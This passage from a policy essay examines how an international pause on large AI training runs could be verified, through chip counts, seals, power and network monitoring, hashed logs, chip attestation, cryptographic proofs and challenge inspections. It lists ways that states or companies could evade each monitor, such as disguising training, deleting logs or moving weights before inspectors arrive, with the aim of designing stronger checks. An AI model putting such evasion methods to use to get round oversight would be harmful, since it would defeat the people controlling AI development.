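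The AI laws in these places therefore do not allow regulators to enter a data centre to check the size of an unreleased model. Existing powers could still help detect a breach, because a company that sold a model trained above the limit would have to answer the Commission's questions about it.

### Military and intelligence computing

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments would almost certainly ask for the same exemption in an AI treaty. American law lets a president refuse a chemical weapons inspection, which suggests that governments might exempt themselves even if the treaty did not allow it.

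Exempting armies and intelligence agencies entirely would undermine a pause. They use the same chips and hire the same companies as everyone else, so a developer could continue a forbidden training run under a defence contract. Other governments would have to assume that this was happening.

The CWC has a more useful precedent in its rules for the most dangerous chemicals, which armies need to test gas masks and antidotes. A member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total for all permitted purposes. It must make most of its supply at a single small facility, which it declares and inspectors visit. An AI treaty could similarly let each state declare one defence cluster with a fixed number of chips. Inspectors would count the chips and check the power supply without seeing what the chips are used for.

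Even a small cluster can reach a low compute limit if it runs for long enough. A thousand H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Under that limit, inspectors would need some evidence besides a chip count that the cluster was not training a general model, but a defence ministry would want to hide what the cluster was doing. The same cluster would need about 79 years to reach Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so counting the chips would be enough.

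### Involving companies before the rules are fixed

American chemical companies helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention from early on, while American drug companies had little say in their government's position on biological inspections and had the Pfizer visit as their example of one. The companies that matter most for a pause are the developers of the largest models, the cloud providers that rent out chips, and the chipmakers. Chinese companies should help design the rules from the beginning, since rules designed by Anthropic and OpenAI would confirm the Chinese government's suspicion that a slowdown is a way to contain China. Universities and small developers also need a say in them if the reporting threshold is as low as 16 H100s.

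AI companies should be involved now, while there is no treaty text to defend. The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI can do for AI what trial inspections did for the CWC, provided that the evaluators publish what they could not see as well as what they found. The pilots should also include a test that the biological trial visits lacked, in which the host tries to hide something. For example, Anthropic could have a small team conceal a modest training run from METR to see whether METR notices.

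PhRMA wanted each drug company to decide what inspectors could learn, and OpenAI now has much the same power over requests for access. That may be acceptable in a pilot. Under a treaty, an AI company should be able to propose another way of answering an inspector's question, but somebody else should decide whether the answer is adequate.

Companies will expect something in return. Governments could offer a single inspection that regulators in every member country accept, sparing developers a separate one in each market. They could also reserve the newest chips for companies that admit inspectors. These incentives would give developers a reason to support the treaty, as the threat of lost exports did for the chemical industry in 1997. A fund to compensate companies for leaks would address a gap the CWC left by exempting the OPCW from liability. Even a generous fund would cover only part of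 the loss if model weights worth billions leaked, so inspectors will need ways to check a training run without handling the weights.

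## Monitoring declared data centres without exposing trade secrets

An AI company would want to hide its model weights, training methods, training data, customers' work and pace of research from inspectors. Governments would want to hide any military or intelligence work done on the same chips.

To check a cap on training compute, an inspector needs to know only how many chips a site has, how they connect to each other, and whether anyone has used them for a forbidden run. But *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains that the evidence on each point tends to reveal other information too.

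| What the inspector needs to know | Obvious evidence | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the site has | Serial numbers and a count on site | How much computing power a state could mobilise in a crisis |
| How the chips connect | Network plans and cabling | Bottlenecks, and how the company organises its largest runs |
| Whether the chips are training or serving customers | Power and network measurements | How busy the site is, and when runs start and stop |
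| Whether a run stayed below the limit | Code, logs and saved copies of the weights | Training methods, data and the model itself |

### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, looked for ways to get this evidence while keeping the secrets inside the building. They interviewed 18 experts and concentrated on sites that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They propose six layers of verification:

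- security features built into the chips
- network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange
- analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, a violation would have a 1 in 64 chance of escaping all six. Real layers would be less independent, because one government might control the buildings, the staff and the chip supplier.

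The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, since they need no new technology. To limit leaks, Baker and colleagues would let whistleblowers report only in private and on narrow subjects. Nobody knows how well these layers would work. That depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. A company that leaves most of a training run to AI agents would need fewer accomplices.

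Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### Counting, sealing and filming chips

The simplest technical check is for inspectors to walk along the racks and compare the serial numbers with the register of chips. They can also put tamper-evident seals on the equipment and point cameras at the doors to check that no chips leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used seals and cameras at nuclear sites for decades. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this at data centres immediately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour and isn't continuous.

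Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 chips, and 1 per cent of them are not as declared, perhaps because someone has replaced them with dummies and moved the real ones elsewhere. Each random check has a 99 per cent chance of picking a properly declared chip. The chance that 300 checks all do so is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one problem. The number of checks depends on the share of chips that are wrong and hardly at all on the size of the site. A sample of 300 would work about as well for a million chips. But if only 0.1 per cent of the chips were wrong, 300 checks would find one just 26 per cent of the time, and the inspectors would need about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent.

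In the first example, the owner has hidden 1,000 chips. If they were H100s, they could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁶. A sample of 300 is therefore more than enough if the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, but barely enough for MIRI's limit.

The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose at random after the owner submits the declaration, that nobody moves chips during the visit, and that every check is reliable. If a check recognised a dummy only half the time, the chance of finding one would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

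Counting chips reveals the site's capacity, and cameras may film staff and equipment layouts. In the MIRI working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that any seal will soon resist tampering by a highly capable state, and so would add guards and sensors. Even perfect seals and cameras would show only where the chips are, so inspectors would need other measurements to learn what the chips compute.

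### Power and network measurements

Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter can help inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre does. Meters are cheap, and inspectors can attach them without touching the company's software. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used measurements from Nvidia's A100 chips to calculate how much hidden work a perfect meter could miss. In the worst case, it could miss as much as the machine's entire declared capacity, because the energy an operation uses varies with the precision of the numbers, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Adding several other restrictions, such as letting inspectors rerun the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the possible hidden work to a small fraction of that capacity.

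Power readings are more useful for telling one kind of work from another. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current flowing into a chip for 23.4 hours and taught software to recognise idling and serving a model. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows that contained training, even when he tried five ways of disguising it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds.

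This is a very good result for such a simple sensor, but it comes from a small experiment. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with a sensor on each of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips. They would also have to supervise the original recording used to teach the software what permitted work looks like. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the software could miss later training without any sign of a problem.

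Power readings can show when a company starts and finishes its experiments. More detailed measurements can reveal much more. Kimpson and colleagues cite researchers who recovered a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions.

Inspectors could also restrict the network instead of measuring it. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code, and the owner would need to make only minor changes to existing equipment. A group of 128 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 60 years to reach 10²⁶. Because it protects secrets well, this is one of the most attractive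 options for a pause with a fairly high limit on training compute. It will become less effective as researchers find ways to train models with less communication between chips.

### Network taps, logs and reruns

To check what the chips compute, inspectors need records that the company can't alter later. Cankaya would create them with hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character of the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The system would work in four steps:

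1. Taps on the network cables copy the traffic between chips and calculate hashes of it.
2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the company keeps the traffic itself.
3. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the company must load the matching records into sealed computers at the site.
4. Those computers rerun the work and give the inspectors an answer in a form that both sides agreed in advance, such as whether the records match the company's declaration.

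The company also needs to log what each computing job was for. AI companies already keep such logs to allocate chips and bill customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job's chip-hours, user, model and data, then publish only the totals for each type of work. If inspectors can confirm what nearly all the chip-hours were for, the unexplained hours will be too few for a forbidden training run.

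Dean and Larsen admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but argue that extra audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. That would be accurate enough for a rule on how a company divides its computing power, but not for a strict cap, because 6 per cent of a month's work by 100,000 H100s is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times MIRI's limit.

Rerunning a sample takes very little computing power. A site with 100,000 chips uses 72 million chip-hours in a month. If the owner had logged a training run as customer service, and it used 1 per cent of those hours, rerunning 300 random chip-hours would have the same 95 per cent chance of including part of it. Inspectors would also have many chances to catch a run that lasts for weeks. Cankaya hopes to keep the cost of the whole system below 10 per cent of that of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 per cent.

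The hardest part is building a sealed room that both sides trust. The inspectors need to know that its computers give correct answers, and the company needs to know that no other information leaves the room. Either side may distrust chips supplied by the other. Cankaya would therefore run the same calculation on machines from different suppliers, compare the results, keep the machines off any outside network and wipe their memory afterwards. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes a similar approach to the hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

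Arms control researchers have worked on the same problem for nuclear warheads. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) discusses information barriers, which let an instrument measure a warhead in detail while keeping the secret data from the inspectors. American and Russian treaties have mostly avoided the problem by counting missiles and bombers. The OPCW's blinding software is a simpler barrier, but its users couldn't tell whether the underlying machine was working. Using duplicate machines would reduce that doubt.

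Several technical problems remain. A rerun has to give the same result as the original, but chips sometimes add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Developers can avoid this when they serve a finished model, and the code for DeepSeek's V4 already gives identical results every time. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the security problem of recognising code and data designed to fool a partial rerun. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports that taps may be unable to read traffic inside data centres that meet the strictest security standards, because those standards require it to be encrypted.

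Engineers have begun to build parts of the system. In August, TIME described a small group of them in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026). Amodo, one of the firms involved, gives more detail in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a pilot with network taps and reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips to check a few agreed claims, such as that the chips are serving a model and not training one, without the AI company having to reveal its weights, training data or customers' data.

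Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs a test site with a few racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the monitoring, and publishes both failures and successes. The results may therefore be more informative than those from a demonstration in which everyone cooperates, but they may not apply to a site with 100,000 chips.

If taps and reruns worked as intended, inspectors would learn very little beyond the agreed answers, though they might be able to tell from the hashes how busy the site was. A failure would be much more serious than with a power meter, because the records in the sealed room could include model weights and customers' documents.

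### Attestation by the chips

An AI chip could also produce the evidence itself. The manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip, and the chip uses the key to sign a record of the software it has loaded or the work it has done. Outsiders can check the signature but can't forge it without the key. Nvidia already sells chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which protects work in progress and can confirm which code is running.

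Attestation can also show inspectors roughly where a chip is without revealing its exact location. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any technical layer. They could also reveal the least, since a chip might report only a total. But the Chinese government would have to trust chips designed by Nvidia, and the American government would have to trust chips designed by Huawei. An owner who extracted a chip's key could forge any report. If the millions of chips already in use were not secure enough, states might also have to replace them.

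One way to avoid replacing existing chips is to attach a secure processor to each one, inside a case that destroys the chip if opened. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version of this in less than two years. In late 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that the tamper-resistant monitoring software needed to read a chip's own measurements did not yet exist.

The same processor could disable a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals in which a large training run can start only after every party has approved it cryptographically. This would prevent violations as well as detect them, but it would also let one government block another country's lawful research. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any tool that both verifies and enforces, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

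### Daley's feedback loop

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. The familiar problems of verification would then make each other worse:

1. Each government fears that monitoring will expose its secrets, so it restricts what inspectors can collect.
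2. With less data, the inspectors are less certain that the other side is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the original fear.

AI speeds up this loop because it can extract more from the same data. Software that can spot a forbidden run in a series of compliance reports may also be able to work out how often a company starts new experiments. Records of broken or idle chips may show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts can combine these clues with satellite images, job advertisements and supply records. A government also has to consider what better software might find in the stored data ten years later.

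Daley's historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much doubt, and how much spying, each government would accept, rather than a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

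The biological weapons protocol also fits the argument, because the limits that protected American secrets helped officials dismiss the visits as useless. The chemical inspections fit it less well, because the Pentagon hosted hundreds of them without a known leak. Experience can therefore weaken the loop, at least where inspectors don't abuse their access.

Daley's advice partly reflects this. He wants the two countries to test monitoring methods together, or at least in parallel, before their positions harden. Scientists spent two decades testing monitoring methods before governments finished the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. AI is changing too fast for that, so he recommends short rounds of testing that the countries can keep revising.

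### Filterability and cryptographic proofs

Daley's main technical requirement is "filterability", meaning that a monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what it collected, kept and passed on. Inspectors' promises to ignore irrelevant secrets would not be enough. The designers would have to state what the system could reveal, test how much leaked when inspectors asked repeated questions or combined the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone stored the results.

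Scher and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach in MIRI's draft treaty. Their technical body would pass all its monitoring data, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments so that each could reach its own conclusion. Each government would then have less reason to doubt the body's verdict, but it would also have more reason to fear giving the body access. Sharing everything might be tolerable under a limit as low as MIRI's, because companies would have stopped most of the research they want to hide, though they would still have existing models to protect.

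In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) is more optimistic than Daley and thinks new tools could make agreements credible without exposing companies' or states' secrets. The best support for this view comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. If inspectors receive only a proof that a site obeyed the rules, even better software can't extract the model from it.

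In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. A company using FlashProve first commits to a particular model, then proves that each reply came from that model. Anthropic mentions verifying limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use. For example, inspectors could check that customers' replies came from models that a pause permits.

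Proofs about finished models would suit a complete halt to training better than a cap on it. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying too heavily on such proofs. Checking that training stays within a limit is probably harder, but it would let some training continue.

Computing overhead has been another obstacle, since earlier proof systems often multiplied the amount of computation a thousandfold or more. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research showing that a "hollow" model that needs little computation can pass some proofs of this kind. A proof covers only the work that a company chooses to prove, so inspectors would still need meters, taps or network limits to make sure the chips weren't also doing something else.

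Even a good proof reveals some information. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial AI services, lists what its system would disclose, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of replies, model changes and outages. The design omits a running count of all requests because it would have shown how busy the service was. Filterability requires this kind of list. But model changes and outages are close to the information that Daley thinks a rival could exploit.

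Daley accepts that a proof can limit what a message reveals. But it can't stop intelligence agencies from combining the message with other sources, or establish how much doubt a government should tolerate. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he doesn't think it shows that a whole monitoring system could keep its secrets from a hostile state.

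He is probably right, but cryptography could still remove much of the commercial opposition. Proofs and sealed reruns are well suited to protecting weights, training data and customers' work, which companies care about most. They are less good at hiding the pace of research or the amount of computing power, which matter more to governments. Even a series of yes-or-no answers can show when something changed. Inspectors could reduce this leak by asking the same questions on a fixed schedule, whether or not the site had started a new run.

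Research on these methods is growing quickly. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss them. But governments cannot yet rely on the more advanced tools. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a post by a self-described non-expert who writes as David (in Somerville), concludes that a pause agreed today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites.

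Inspectors can use seals, cameras and an electricity meter to verify that data centres are shut down, while learning almost nothing about the company's models. But everyone who uses those models would lose access to them. Better monitoring would let the data centres switch back on for permitted work, so companies have a commercial reason to help develop that monitoring before a pause begins.

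## Inspecting a suspected secret training run

Meters, seals and cameras can only monitor declared data centres. A government or company that wanted to break a pause could leave a data centre off the register, or use a declared one for a run it never reported. Inspectors would then need something like the CWC's challenge inspection, redesigned for evidence that can disappear in minutes.

### The nuclear programme that inspectors missed

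Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check that the declared reactor fuel was still there, and it always was. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site.

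*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) traces the failure to detect Iraq's nuclear programme to a system that focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The IAEA had a legal right to request special inspections elsewhere but had never used it at an undeclared site. It uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, with sweeping powers from the Security Council and help from a defector and American satellites. That June, Iraqi soldiers near Falluja kept inspectors out of a base while lorries drove off with enrichment equipment. The inspectors photographed the lorries, and the soldiers fired over their heads.

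The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement called the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have since brought into force. These states declare more of their nuclear industry. Inspectors can ask to see other places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also swab surfaces to test for traces of uranium. The IAEA decides on these visits itself, so no government has to accuse another. It still depends on intelligence agencies for many of its leads.

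Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states under the protocol are known to have attempted a serious violation, and undiscovered violations would be missing from the record. The protocol is also voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline to sign it.

### Where suspicion would come from

The IAEA's experience suggests that an AI inspectorate would need its own ways of finding undeclared sites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods of detecting forbidden training runs or data centres and suggests how a cheat might evade each one.

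| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | How a cheat could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Nobody's | Build underground; release heat into a lake or the sea |
| Whistleblowers | Nobody's | Keep the project small and secret |
| Energy monitoring | Nobody's | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
| Customs data | Nobody's | Make chips at home or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Nobody's | Buy through shell companies |
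| Data centre inspections | The suspected state's | Hide chips; falsify logs |
| Chip factory inspections | The suspected state's | Hide production capacity |
| AI developer inspections | The suspected state's | Hide code; use an unregistered organisation |
| Chip location tracking | Chipmakers' | Alter the chip; fake its location |
| Reporting by the chip itself | Chipmakers' | Alter its built-in software; spread the run over many sites |

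Wasil and colleagues drew their list from published research and informal interviews, and did not test any of the methods. One precedent they cite is discouraging. In 2021 Nvidia sold chips designed to slow down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit on one model, and in 2022 outsiders bypassed it entirely.

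Koopmanschap and Barten later described a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four below that size. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s. It fits into 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.

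*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that satellites are most useful while a hidden site is being built or maintained, and that the site is much harder to detect once it is running. Inspectors should therefore also search archived satellite images from before the pause.

Electricity records produce more false leads. Data centres draw nearly constant power, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories. Cryptocurrency mines can also cause false leads. The United States alone has 137 known mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts.

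Investigators can use chip sales records to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. In the figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, about 4.5 million leading AI chips have no identified owner. They expect that investigators could trace all but around a million, which is enough for ten clusters of 100,000. They therefore can't rule out a well-hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think a site of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

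An insider could reveal where a site is and what it is used for. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of whom are critical to developing the most advanced models. Their draft treaty would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting violations and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

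Financial rewards could also encourage whistleblowers. The American financial regulator pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information, and three people shared $83 million after reporting the bank Merrill Lynch. But a government might regard such rewards as paying its citizens to betray it. A state could also cut its staff off from the outside world, so Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person.

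These sources are strongest together. A satellite image of unexplained cooling towers is a weak reason by itself to enter a building, but it becomes a good one if a shipment of 20,000 chips also disappeared nearby and a technician has described the project.

### Testing the chemical timetable

Suppose that inspectors suspect a site with 100,000 H100s, which together perform 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second at 40 per cent of peak speed. The CWC lets a host keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for up to 120 hours after notice, or 432,000 seconds. In that time the chips could perform

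4 × 10¹⁹ × 432,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These chips would reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours, so they could complete 17 runs of that size before inspectors entered the site.

| Chips at the site | Computation in 120 hours | In 24 hours | In 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| 10,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²³ | 2.9 × 10²² |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.5 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²¹ |

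The delay matters much less if the limit is high. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the largest of these sites 289 days, so inspectors who arrived five days after notice would probably catch it in progress.

A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips is also close to the worst case. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would use about 130 megawatts, well within the range satellites can detect. Panda (2026) draws on nuclear verification in *Trust, but P(verify)* to warn against planning for worst cases. A secret site with 1,000 chips is more plausible and would need 29 days to reach even MIRI's limit, so five days' notice would allow time for only about a sixth of that run.

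But a cheat would use the notice to hide evidence, which takes very little time however large the site is. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Staff could send it elsewhere in under half an hour over an ordinary data centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, and they could delete the logs in minutes. Even the IAEA's two-hour notice would leave enough time for both, so inspectors need a way to preserve the evidence before they tell the host they are coming.

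### What survives after a run

A chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions, and it loses the contents of its working memory when the power goes off. A pipe that has carried nerve agent, by contrast, can retain chemical traces. Inspectors who arrive late may therefore be able to show that a site could have performed a training run, but not that it did.

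| Evidence | What it can show afterwards | How easily the host could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the racks | The size of the cluster and, from serial numbers, who bought it | Slowly at a large site, within hours at a small one |
| Cooling plant and transformers | That the building could have held a large cluster | Only with weeks of visible work |
| Electricity company's records | When the site was busy, and roughly how busy | Only with the company's help |
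| Logs and saved weights | What the chips computed | In minutes, unless a copy exists elsewhere |
| Hashes of logs, already held by inspectors | Whether anyone has since changed the logs | Not at all |

The chips are the best physical evidence because the servers that hold them are heavy. An Nvidia server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so removing 100,000 chips would mean moving some 1,600 tonnes, or 80 loads for a 20-tonne lorry, which inspectors at the gate would notice. Removing 10,000 chips would take eight loads and 1,000 only one, so staff could empty a small site overnight.

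A treaty can ban undeclared clusters as well as large training runs, as MIRI's draft does. An unregistered warehouse holding 10,000 chips would then be a violation, even if inspectors couldn't tell what the chips had computed.

Owning the chips is legal at declared sites, so the evidence has to come from records. The safest approach is to preserve those records continuously. Each operator would log its computing jobs, much as Dean and Larsen propose, and send the inspectorate a hash of the log every hour. The operator could then no longer rewrite the log after receiving notice of an inspection. It could still have recorded false entries, so inspectors would also need power readings and reruns of the logged jobs.

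Preserving records remotely is a weaker substitute. At a declared site, when the inspectorate sends notice of an inspection, its equipment could copy the logs to locked storage. It has no equipment at an undeclared site, so it could only order others, such as the electricity company, the internet provider and the chip supplier, to keep their records. This would work well against a company that was deceiving its government. If the government was cheating, it could order those firms to destroy the records.

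The choice between these methods depends on how fast a site could break the limit. Inspectors could rely on hourly hashes and occasional visits for a declared cluster that would need months to do so. A cluster that would need only hours requires continuous monitoring, because an inspection prompted by suspicion would come too late to stop the run.

### Changing the procedure step by step

MIRI's draft includes a fairly detailed procedure for AI challenge inspections, modelled on the CWC's. It is much faster than the CWC procedure, but has a serious weakness in how an inspection begins.

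| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | MIRI's draft | A stronger version for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "All appropriate information" | "Credible information" | Two independent signs, or one direct one |
| Who can start it | Another member state | A state, or the council after analysis by the treaty's technical body | A state or the inspectorate |
| Who can stop it | Three quarters of the council | Any council member | Nobody, within a yearly quota |
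| Longest wait for access | 120 hours after notice | 24 hours after the council's decision | 2 hours at declared sites, 24 elsewhere |
| What the host must preserve | Records of traffic leaving the site | Nothing specified | Logs, stored data and outside firms' records |

The evidence needed to justify an inspection should be less than proof, since the purpose of the inspection is to find proof. A satellite image and an unexplained electricity load would be enough together, as would a single document from an insider that named the site. The inspectorate could review secret intelligence privately and tell the other parties only that the intelligence met the standard.

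The draft also lets a state raise a concern before requesting an inspection. The other side then has five days to explain, which adds to the delay. Where evidence could disappear, inspectors should preserve the records before asking for an explanation.

MIRI's draft requires its executive council to decide by consensus, so either of the first two members, the United States and China, could veto an inspection of its own territory. The CWC's rule is better because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council votes against it.

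In a council of two, however, nobody could block an inspection under that rule, because neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. A quota could protect both countries instead. The proposal by Scher and colleagues already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country. If each side could use its share of these inspections without anyone's approval, it would have a reason to save them for serious suspicions.

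**Notice.** Inspectors can't reach a site within two hours if they have to book flights from The Hague. They would need permanent offices near the main clusters of data centres, with visas and equipment in place. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, about thirty American inspectors did something similar for thirteen years, living beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watching every lorry that left. In the United States, private owners could still insist on a warrant, so a judge would have to be available at all hours.

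**What the host freezes.** Once notified of an inspection, the host would stop deleting data, keep every chip on the site and close outside connections that could carry away a model's weights. It could keep serving customers through a slow connection that inspectors monitored. Shutting down the whole site would be simpler but expensive. At $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 idle chips would cost their owner about $4.8 million a day, and a rival might request an inspection to cause that loss. Deleting records after notice should itself be a violation, so that a host could not benefit from destroying them.

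Managed access would work roughly as it does at a chemical plant, but inspectors would begin by counting chips and checking serial numbers. An appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes how a host might hide extra chips among declared ones, put them in secret rooms or move them out of a room before inspectors reach it. Inspectors could compare the building with its plans and check everything that leaves a room they have not yet searched. To get evidence of what the chips computed, inspectors could select logged jobs and rerun them in a sealed room, without seeing the weights.

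*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest clusters, partly to protect trade secrets. That is sensible for routine visits, but challenge inspectors have to be able to enter any building, because part of their job is to find out how large a hidden cluster is.

The CWC allows 30 days for a final report, by which time 1,000 chips could have completed another training run at MIRI's compute limit. AI inspectors could send a factual summary within two days, listing the chips they counted, the records they checked and every request the host refused. They could also leave a sealed copy of the logs at the site and keep its hash, so that both sides could consult the same evidence in a later dispute.

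A full inspection of this kind is not yet possible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an AI auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could start counting chips and watching the gates sooner, and these would be the most important tasks at an undeclared site.

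### Inspections without an accuser

No state has ever requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection, partly because the accuser faces the diplomatic consequences alone. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari suggest in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that an AI treaty could avoid this problem by triggering an inspection automatically when monitoring equipment detects an anomaly in computing activity, so that no government would have to make an accusation.

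Their proposal grew out of an April 2026 workshop at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They analysed the centre's database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used inspectors from an international organisation 4.9 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, the parties used international inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time. International organisations used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other.

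The researchers conclude that a treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. This makes practical sense, since hundreds of states can't easily organise inspections of one another. But the precedent is weaker than they suggest, because fewer than half of the multilateral cases used such an inspectorate. If it followed precedent, an agreement between only the United States and China would rely on American and Chinese inspectors.

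They also report that every clause in the database that protects satellites and other national technical means from interference comes from a two-party treaty, and say that such protection would be novel in a multilateral AI treaty. It would be unusual, but Scher and colleagues point to similar language in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has many members but has never taken effect.

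Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would continuously collect data from power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit when the data looked wrong, when a state asked, or as part of a routine schedule. Daley imagines a similar system for the United States and China, in which a jointly run secretariat would compare records of chip use with inventories and request managed access if they didn't match.

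False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 large data centres and each month flags 1 per cent of those following the rules. That produces about 120 false alarms a year. If one site is cheating and the network has a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. Inspectors would waste most of their time, and governments would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

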